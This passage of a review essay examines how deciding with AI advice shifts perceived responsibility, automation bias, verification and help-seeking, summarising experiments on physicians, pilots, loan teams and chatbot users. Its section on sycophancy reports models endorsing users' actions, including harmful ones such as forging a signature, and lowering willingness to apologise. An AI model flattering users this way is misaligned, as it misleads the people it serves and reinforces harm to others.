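The contrast between the AI and the ordinary system is weaker for the driver. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active (95% confidence interval about 6 to 29), which overlaps with the interval for the AI (17 to 38). The statistical model for the follow-up didn't find a significant drop (p = 0.16), but the experiment was small. Any warning device, with or without AI, may relieve drivers of some blame.

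### Why a physician and a loan officer seem to get different verdicts

Two studies that compare an AI with a human colleague seem to contradict each other. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* that people assign less responsibility to humans when a physician gets advice from an AI instead of a colleague. In the loan scenarios of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI instead of another person.

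Most of the contradiction comes from which humans the researchers counted. Krügel and colleagues had 1,653 people in Germany read a story about a physician checking a patient's scan for a tumour. Participants separately rated the responsibility of the physician, the adviser, the hospital's management and others from 0 to 6. The lower figure is the total for all the humans, which included no colleague when the adviser was an AI. Participants gave the hospital's management and the AI's developers extra responsibility in that case, but not enough to make up for the missing colleague. They rated the physician slightly higher with an AI.

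The loan scenarios show the same pattern when the points given to the humans are added together. In the version about an employee called Jo, participants divided 100 points between Jo and a teammate.

| Responsibility assigned to | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, out of 6 | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Physician's adviser, out of 6 | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| All humans in the medical story, wrong diagnosis | 15.77 | 13.70 |
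| Jo, out of 100 | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| All humans on the loan team, out of 100 | 100 | 64.1 |

In both studies, replacing a colleague with an AI reduced the total responsibility assigned to humans but increased the amount assigned to the remaining person. The lower total might worry a patient who wants somebody to answer for a mistake, but it doesn't help a physician who hopes that an AI will take the blame, because her own rating didn't fall.

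The increase was much larger for Jo than for the physician, probably in part because Jo and the teammate shared a single slider. If we turn the medical ratings into shares of the responsibility held by the physician and adviser, the physician's share rises from 59% to 75%:

5.02 ÷ (5.02 + 3.49) = 59% with a colleague

5.22 ÷ (5.22 + 1.78) = 75% with an AI.

Most of that increase comes from the AI receiving less responsibility than the colleague did.

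The roles also differed. The physician always made the final decision and already had a rating near the top of the scale. Jo and the teammate worked together, and the scenario didn't say who had caused the mistake, so participants had more reason to ask which of them could have prevented it. The manager also makes the final decision, so her position is closer to the physician's.

Following the AI's advice also did little to reduce the physician's perceived responsibility. After a wrong diagnosis, participants held physicians about equally responsible whether they had followed bad AI advice or overruled good AI advice. When the adviser was human, they held physicians who followed bad advice slightly less responsible than those who overruled good advice (4.97 against 5.23). Following advice made more difference in the punishment experiment, perhaps because ignoring generous advice suggests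 selfish motives, whereas few people would suspect a physician of wanting to miss a tumour.

### When the human barely reviews the decision

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports the largest shift in responsibility. In the study, 300 people each received one of three versions of a legal case in which a recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating evidence. They rated the human reviewer and the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

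| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

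The reviewer's authority and opportunity to intervene changed along with the AI's role, so the drop from 5.56 to 3.87 shouldn't be treated as the protection from blame a person gets by using more AI. Participants may have blamed the reviewer less because the reviewer had less power to prevent the mistake, which would also be reasonable if a human assistant had done the analysis. Liu and Li also couldn't establish why 18 of the 318 people they screened were missing from the final sample, or whether any had already read a version of the case.

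Still, the result suggests an uncomfortable possibility. If a manager says that the software did the analysis and she only approved it, people might blame her less than if she had examined the evidence herself. That probably depends on whether she was able to do more. In the story, the reviewer had a limited role, but a manager who had the timesheets in front of her and chose not to check them might look careless. (Critics of automation often have the opposite concern, that people become "moral crumple zones" who absorb the blame for systems they barely control.)

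### Do people expect more protection than they get?

People who follow an AI's advice seem to get slightly less blame from others than people who decide alone. Following an AI's advice has no clear advantage over following a colleague's, and the colleague usually takes more of the responsibility than an AI does. Delegating a task to a machine may, however, have an advantage over delegating it to a person. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which observers punished delegators less for a bad outcome when the task had gone to a machine.

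It's harder to say whether people overestimate this protection, because none of these experiments compared the blame decision-makers expected with the blame observers assigned for the same decision. The fourth loan study comes fairly close. Some of its 601 participants imagined being on the team, and others judged Jo in the same situation. With an AI teammate, people assigned 55.6 points to themselves and 64.1 to Jo. Anyone who expected observers to be as lenient as they were to themselves would have underestimated the blame by about 8.5 points.

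People may be too optimistic about sharing blame with an AI, but the AI didn't seem to cause this optimism in the loan study. With a human teammate, people assigned themselves 45.3 points and Jo 55.1, a gap that wasn't significantly different from the one with an AI. By contrast, Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for somebody else's.

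Courts may be less forgiving than participants in an experiment. Leib and colleagues mention fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI-generated advice. Relying on AI didn't spare these lawyers a fine, though we can't tell from their cases whether the fines would have been larger without it.

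## Does feeling less responsible lead to worse decisions?

If the manager feels less responsible after talking with the chatbot, her employee is worse off only if she also decides less carefully. There is plenty of evidence from simulated cockpits and clinics that people follow machines when they shouldn't, but it is much less clear that they do so because they feel less responsible. In some experiments, changing who had to answer for a decision also changed accuracy, but these experiments rarely measured how responsible people felt.

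### Two kinds of automation error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka's NASA report *Automation* calls commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The manager would do this if she accepted the chatbot's mistaken claim that two shifts overlapped. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. She would make this error if the chatbot overlooked an email that supported the employee and she never looked for one.

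Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

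Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Their gains when the aid worked outweighed their losses when it failed. So even a strong automation bias doesn't mean people would decide better without the machine.

### Reasons for overreliance that don't involve responsibility

People might fail to check an AI's advice because they trust it too much, because checking is tedious, or because the AI really is a better judge than they are. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats delegating and checking as rational choices by a worker who weighs costs against benefits. A much simpler version of this idea shows why it's hard to tell the causes of overreliance apart. Checking is worthwhile if

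e × q × L > c

where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the mistake, L is how much the person minds the mistake, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has misread the timesheets. Checking them herself would take an hour and give her a 50% chance of noticing a mistake if there is one. If she would give more than 20 hours of her time to avoid a wrongful dismissal, she should check, since 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. If she trusts the chatbot more and puts the chance of a mistake at 2%, she should check only if avoiding the dismissal is worth more than 100 hours to her.

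Each cause of overreliance affects a different part of the formula. Trust lowers e, a deadline raises c, and someone who can't make sense of timesheets has a low q. Feeling less responsible would lower L, because the manager would treat less of the harm as hers to answer for. Any of these can lead her not to check, so a researcher who sees only that she didn't check can't tell why.

The theoretical paper finds that a small change in any of these can also make someone switch from always checking AI's work to never checking it. It concludes that AI magnifies differences between people who are good at verifying its work and people who aren't. The paper does not estimate how large these effects are in real jobs.

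Accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it can also be the right choice. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time on a type of question and a manager is right 70% of the time, she will usually do better by accepting its answer than by trusting her own. Feeling responsible for the decision might even lead her to accept it.

### When people have to answer for their performance

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a failure to take other information into account combined with a belief that the automated aid had better judgment. On this explanation, accountability helps if it makes people keep watching the gauges and take the readings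 into account. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, counts the experiment among several in which accountability improved performance, but notes that most research on accountability has been about how people deal with other people.

In an earlier experiment, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so being held accountable by an experimenter added little.

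Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the automated systems and less likely to make errors. This is some of the most direct evidence that felt responsibility, rather than a formal demand, goes with better checking. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after finding that the accountability they had imposed had no effect. They also couldn't randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, so conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, which is a reason to be careful with their accounts of how they made decisions.

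Skitka's report on the student flights contains similar correlations. After the flights, students rated whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). With only 39 students, the second correlation could plausibly be between about 0.43 and 0.81.

Students' belief that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (r = 0.44 and r = 0.59), so trust could explain much of the same pattern. Students also answered these questions after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been acknowledging that it had taken over some of the work. They may have read "responsibility for the gauges" as the job of watching them rather than accountability for mistakes, and a student could leave that job to the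 aid and still feel terrible about missing a warning.

A second experiment in the report tested whether adding another person would reduce errors. Forty-eight students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members of each pair told to monitor the system. Having a second person monitor should reduce errors, but diffusion of responsibility should increase them. Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The two effects might have cancelled out, or the second student might have been too busy with the arithmetic problems Skitka assigned as extra work.

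Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors either. Explaining how automation misleads people did reduce commission errors, but not omission errors. Students who received this explanation averaged 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation may have worked by changing what students believed about the aid, without making them feel any more responsible.

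In ordinary work, people seem to check more when they expect to answer to someone. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that workers verified AI output especially when they were accountable to people outside the business. One worker said accountability would "still remain with me". But work for outsiders may also be more important or more technical, which would give workers a reason to check it even if nobody could penalize them.

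### Telling physicians who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the trial that bears most directly on this question. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the national medical licensing exam.

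For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own. Before starting, physicians in three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. One group's statement gave physicians full responsibility, and another's divided it equally. The third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", also saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or reminders.

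| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu and Wu converted confidence ratings from a seven-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1. If a physician's average confidence is 0.9 and five of ten diagnoses are correct, the error is

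|0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4.

A lower number is better. It doesn't mean that the physician is more often right, only that their confidence matches their results more closely.

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. Each group made 240 diagnoses, and the full-responsibility group got one more right than the control group. The group given reminders got 30 more right than the control group, a gain of 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7, P = .004).

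Physicians made 23 fewer correct diagnoses with equal responsibility than in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance (P = .07). The effect on calibration was much clearer (P < .001). If the physicians' errors were mostly due to overconfidence, their average confidence was about 0.88 with equal responsibility and 0.74 in the control group, without their being right more often.

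This looks like diffusion of responsibility, which Liu and Wu suggest as an explanation. But they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they acknowledge that the explanation is therefore unproven. Some of their other results fit it poorly. Compared with the control and full-responsibility groups, physicians in the equal and reminder groups agreed with the AI more, changed their diagnoses more often, and were less inclined to take sole credit for the result. So the most accurate and least accurate groups both shared credit with the AI.

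Physicians in those two groups also changed their diagnoses about equally often. Since all four groups were similarly accurate before seeing the advice, those who received reminders must have been better at choosing when to change. A reminder might have made them feel more responsible at that moment, or it might just have made them look at the case again, which a message that didn't mention responsibility could also have done.

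The trial has other limits. The groups were small, the cases weren't real patients, and physicians knew which statement about responsibility they had read. Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation, which would put exactly 24 people in every group only about once in a thousand times, so the paper may not fully explain how the platform filled the groups. The calibration error of 0.040 is also surprisingly low, since chance alone would put even a well-calibrated physician's score on ten cases off by around 0.1. Overconfidence and underconfidence may have cancelled out in the calculation.

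Liu and Wu preregistered the study but entered it in a clinical trial registry only after collecting the data. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low and granted an exception, but advised readers to be careful with claims about the main outcomes. The improvement with reminders is promising enough to repeat the study with more physicians, some of whom should see a reminder with no mention of responsibility.

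### Accepting an AI's answer as your own

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it, as someone might with a calculator. One of their definitions of surrender includes deferring responsibility to the AI, along with judgment and effort. In their experiments, they measured answers and confidence but did not ask people how responsible they felt.

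Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and Shaw and Nave secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

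In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because people may have opened the chatbot mainly when they were stuck, and many would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. A better measure is how accuracy changed across all puzzles, including those where people never opened the chatbot. The table compares the first experiment with the third, in which some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

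| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot reduced people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by about 25. Pay and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people overruled from 20% to 42%.

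The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, so it doesn't show that people check more when they have something at stake. Someone who has just learned that the chatbot got a puzzle wrong has a good reason to trust it less on the next one. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy by 22 points on puzzles without AI, more than the 15-point gain when the AI was wrong, so much of the improvement may have come from people trying harder in general. The gap in accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong advice hardly changed.

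In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%, but participants under time pressure followed wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72% and 75%). When Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments, they found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer rather than correct it, though the estimate was very uncertain (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). Some people under pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave a different wrong answer.

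Trust was a more consistent predictor. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more affected by whether it was right, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less affected. These are correlations too, but they are consistent with people following wrong answers because they believe them.

The confidence ratings also raise doubts about whether feeling less responsible is the cause. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged 77% confidence, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. By the measure used in the physician trial, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from roughly 20 points to 26. Shaw and Nave describe surrender as adopting the AI's judgment as one's own. Someone who does that may feel fully responsible for the answer but misjudge how good it is.

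Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave consider AI as influential as intuition and deliberation in decision-making today. Puzzles with a single right answer can't establish that for decisions such as dismissals, where the manager may care about fairness as well as accuracy and has to live with the result. Shaw and Nave suggest testing whether personal accountability changes how readily people surrender.

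### Evidence from everyday conversations

Outside experiments, researchers can see what people ask a chatbot but rarely what they decide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The study used Claude models to classify the conversations by three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments, or hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values.

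Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In many of the cases where users handed actions over to the AI, they asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives and seemed to send them with few changes.

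These figures describe a risk of harm. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had actually taken a step they regretted or one that didn't reflect their values. The true figure is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

In one group of about 50 such conversations, people talked about responsibility in different ways after a bad result. Sharma and colleagues' summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me", "you made me do stupid things" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the first, the person disowns the message, and in the second, they blame the chatbot. The third is self-blame, much like that of Woolley and Sah's participants, who felt worse after following bad advice against their own judgment. All three come from after the person regretted sending the message, so they are weak evidence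 of how responsible the person felt before sending it.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more positive ratings than average, while those with signs of regretted actions or value judgments received fewer. People may like having a decision made for them until it goes wrong. This could be because it relieves them of responsibility, or because a confident answer or a well-written message is pleasant to receive.

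*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking an AI to supply an interpretation, judgment, decision or finished message from asking for help working it out. "What should my fitness goals be?" is the first kind of request, and "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is the second. The researchers classified about 140,000 messages donated by 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. Among personal questions, the share that asked the AI to supply the answer rose between late 2022 and August 2026.

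Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common kind of personal request to the AI. Asking it to make or approve a decision was the most common kind overall, but it ranked fourth in the donors' own estimates. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. If people don't notice how often they ask for a decision, that may also be why they don't report low responsibility on a questionnaire.

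Donors gave different reasons for relying on AI. One mentioned "decision overwhelm" and wanting something else to take care of it, which sounds like a wish to be free of responsibility. Another described self-doubt and worry about doing the wrong thing, and may have asked for help because they felt too responsible.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed an upcoming personal decision with an AI that some of them believed was another person. People asked their partner to supply the answer in 20.0% of messages when they thought it was an AI and 11.1% when they thought it was human. The AI wrote differently when it was presented as human, which may explain some of the difference.

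The result suggests that people hand over more of a decision to an AI than to a stranger. It doesn't show that they make worse decisions, because Cheng and colleagues chose questions without a correct answer and didn't follow up on what people did. Asking "what should I do?" also doesn't mean that someone has stopped feeling responsible. The manager might ask it because the decision weighs on her.

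### Does felt responsibility cause the effect?

None of these studies shows that people made worse decisions because an AI made them feel less responsible. Only a few measured both responsibility and performance, and their results were mixed.

The experiment of Wiles and colleagues on "AI employees" comes closest to testing the full chain from AI involvement to reduced responsibility to worse decisions. In one subgroup of managers, those who read that an AI employee had drafted the documents accepted less accountability for them and found fewer errors. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the description may well have caused both changes, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other. Managers who read that an AI employee had been on the team for six months may have assumed that its work was reliable and so checked it less, and separately felt that the AI should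 answer for its mistakes.

*Don't blame me* found that responsibility and performance can also move in opposite directions. Its 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone and had a few seconds in each of ten critical situations to choose how to rescue it. An AI either left all six possible actions available or narrowed them to four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it never removed the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility.

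People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others but made the best decisions, because the AI had left them almost no wrong actions to choose. People with two or four actions felt about as responsible as those with all six and were no more accurate. So people can feel much less responsible and still make excellent decisions when the AI is right. If the AI had removed the correct action, the same people would have crashed more drones, however responsible they felt.

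To show that feeling less responsible causes worse decisions, researchers would need to change felt responsibility without changing trust, effort or the options available. Rose and colleagues used a statistical mediation analysis and found that lower ownership accounted for lower responsibility. A similar analysis with decision quality as the final outcome would be a start, but the cause could still run the other way. A manager who accepts the chatbot's conclusion after a quick glance may feel less responsible for the dismissal because she didn't check.

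## Does deciding with an AI make people less willing to ask others for help?

If the manager doesn't notice the chatbot's mistakes, a colleague in HR still might. They may know that the clocking-in machine broke down that month, or that the company gave someone else only a warning for the same thing. But the manager has to ask first, and a conversation with an AI could stop her at several points before she does.

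Before people ask for help, they usually notice a problem, realise they can't solve it alone, feel responsible for solving it, and choose whom to ask. A chatbot could interrupt or assist each step.

| Step | How the chatbot could interrupt it | How the chatbot could assist it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | It agrees that the timesheets prove fraud, so she sees nothing left to check | It raises an innocent explanation that she hadn't considered |
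| Recognising that she can't settle it alone | Its fluent answer makes her think she knows enough | It warns her that it has no information about how the company handled similar cases |
| Feeling that it is hers to settle | It seems to her that the two of them have already dealt with it | Explaining the case reminds her that she will have to sign the letter |
| Choosing whom to ask | It is available at midnight and she doesn't fear its judgment | It suggests ringing HR and helps her work out what to ask |

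Asking a chatbot is also a way of asking for help. The manager loses little by asking it instead of ringing HR, unless her colleague there would have told her something the chatbot didn't. The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* gives an example from Jean Rhodes, a psychologist who studies how college students seek help. A student who asks a chatbot how to change their major might learn only that they need the registrar's office, whereas an adviser might ask why they want to change and uncover a bigger problem. A chatbot could also ask why, but an adviser may already know the student.

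### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still recognise the limits of their knowledge when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that AI models were likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

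The drop was largest in an experiment with 310 people, where those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time and those who could request AI advice declined 3%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* also reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different comparisons, since the accuracy figures combine the unpaid groups from several experiments and only one experiment measured confidence.

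In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Said "I don't know", without AI | Said "I don't know", with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
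| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. In experiments 3 and 4, which reminded them of the payment at every question, it also made them more willing to say "I don't know". They asked for advice less often too, about 4.5 times out of six in experiment 3 instead of 5.3. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and it cost them. At the rates for experiment 3, a paid participant with AI would get 16% of the answers right and 76% wrong, for an average result of

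6 × 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36 cents.

Without AI, the average loss would be about 3 cents.

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if you think you're more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in experiment 2 mistakenly trusted it and rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so answering was reasonable given what they believed.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its answers were nearly always wrong, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that. When the researchers tried newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to those models might reasonably expect a good answer about a film. The experiments also can't show how often people would say "I don't know" when using an AI that is usually right. In that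 case, saying it less often could be an improvement.

People can say "I don't know" without asking for help, and they can ask a colleague to check an answer they already have, so declining to answer doesn't directly measure willingness to ask for help. Participants could ask only the AI, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. In one sense, people with AI asked for more help, since they requested advice on about five of the six questions. They seem to have recognised that they needed help, asked the AI for it, and then considered the question settled. In experiment 4, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and "I don't know" almost disappeared there too.

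### An AI that takes your side

People have even less reason to ask for help when they don't see a problem, and a sycophantic AI, one that agrees with users too readily, can hide it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This figure probably means 49 percentage points, because it matches the average of the results for three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47). In the first set, general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. In the third set, users described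 harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the actions in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Some talked to an agreeable model that took their side, others to a critical one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the agreeable model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by about half a point (10%). Participants apologised or admitted fault in 50% of the letters they wrote to the other person after talking to the agreeable model, compared with 75% after talking to the critical one.

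The study had no neutral AI, so part of the gap may come from the critical model making people more apologetic. The effect also doesn't depend on the adviser being a machine, since in a related experiment with imagined conflicts, agreement had much the same effect on people who believed the reply came from a person. A friend who always takes your side could do the same harm, but the models took people's side more often than other people did.

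Making up after an argument is also different from asking for help, but both involve going to another person and admitting something uncomfortable, and people who are sure they are right have less reason to do either. If the chatbot agrees that the timesheets prove fraud, the manager may see no point in calling HR or asking the employee what happened. This could happen even if she feels entirely responsible for the dismissal.

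### Asking without looking incompetent

People who know they need help may avoid asking a colleague because it means admitting that they can't manage alone, a problem researchers call the help-seeker's dilemma. *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, by Zhao, describes a survey that followed more than 400 people who had joined their organisation less than six months earlier. Newcomers who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, since asking can also show initiative. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask an AI. Asking an AI was associated with getting work done faster, and asking colleagues with a stronger sense of belonging.

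The survey can't show how many of the more fearful newcomers would have asked a colleague for help if they hadn't had AI, and how many would have struggled on alone.

Their fear may also be exaggerated. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or another participant for five minutes. Those who talked to another participant found them much less judgmental than expected. Someone who always asks an AI never finds this out. However, the listeners were told to be supportive, and a new employee's boss may not be.

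*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how using AI affects people's willingness to ask colleagues for help. In the study, 248 knowledge workers read scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day. The worker had used AI in only some of the scenarios. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

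| Task | Change in ratings when the worker had used AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Finding information | −0.12 (not significant) |

The average drop was 0.24 points. Seeking reassurance about one's own view comes closest to talking through a decision, and the drop in that behavior could have been due to chance.

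Ratings were about 0.31 points higher when colleagues could see the conversation with the AI than when it was private. Since about half the scenarios were of each kind, private use must have lowered ratings by roughly 0.4 points and visible use by less than 0.1. Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation wouldn't need the problem explained from scratch and would know they had already tried. So people who have used AI privately may still want a colleague's help but find it more awkward to ask.

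The scenarios measured intentions towards imaginary colleagues and didn't test whether anyone would really ask for help. The participants were also all regular AI users who didn't distrust it, so the results may not apply to workers who are more sceptical.

A far larger survey, of more than 22,000 employees, points in the same direction but is weak evidence. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of employees who regularly use AI now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers ask colleagues for second opinions less often. The survey comes from MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, and relies on people's own accounts of how their habits have changed. The 74% could also include people who only ask a chatbot how to format a spreadsheet. MyIQ acknowledges that the findings don't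 establish that AI directly weakens relationships at work.

### Therapists, doctors and classmates

Even a short conversation with an AI can change whom people want to talk to next. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference held whether people had originally wanted an AI or a person. The human partner was a stranger, though, so the result doesn't show that people would choose an AI over a friend or a therapist. In a further study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people only when the conversations turned personal.

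Therapy-style conversations may have a similar effect. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments with 1,175 people, in which GPT-4 Turbo acted as a therapist for some participants and a neutral interviewer for others. Those who talked to the "therapist" reported better mental health regarding their problem and were less willing to seek therapy from a person. These results may be connected, because people who feel better have less need for a therapist. Whether they lose anything depends on whether the improvement lasts, which ratings taken after one brief conversation can't show.

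Surveys also find that people who favour AI are less inclined to see professionals, but it isn't clear which comes first. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* found this pattern in a sample of Saudi women that was well below its planned size. The study notes that women who were already reluctant to seek professional care may have turned to AI for that reason. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who were more inclined to take medical questions to a hospital specialist were less inclined to use a chatbot, perhaps because they had less use for one.

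Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to an AI for emotional support. Most already had clinical care, and respondents' most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. They seem to have avoided other people because they felt too strongly that the problem was theirs to deal with, which is almost the opposite of diffusion of responsibility.

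Chatbots can also lead people to human help. Several NHS talking therapy services in England have put a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. The chatbot asks about people's symptoms, collects other details the service needs, and attaches this information to a referral, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments*. *A chatbot helped more people access mental health services* reports that the chatbot increased referrals, particularly among groups less likely to seek help. People from gender minorities valued being able to refer themselves without facing a person's judgment, according to research cited in *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*.

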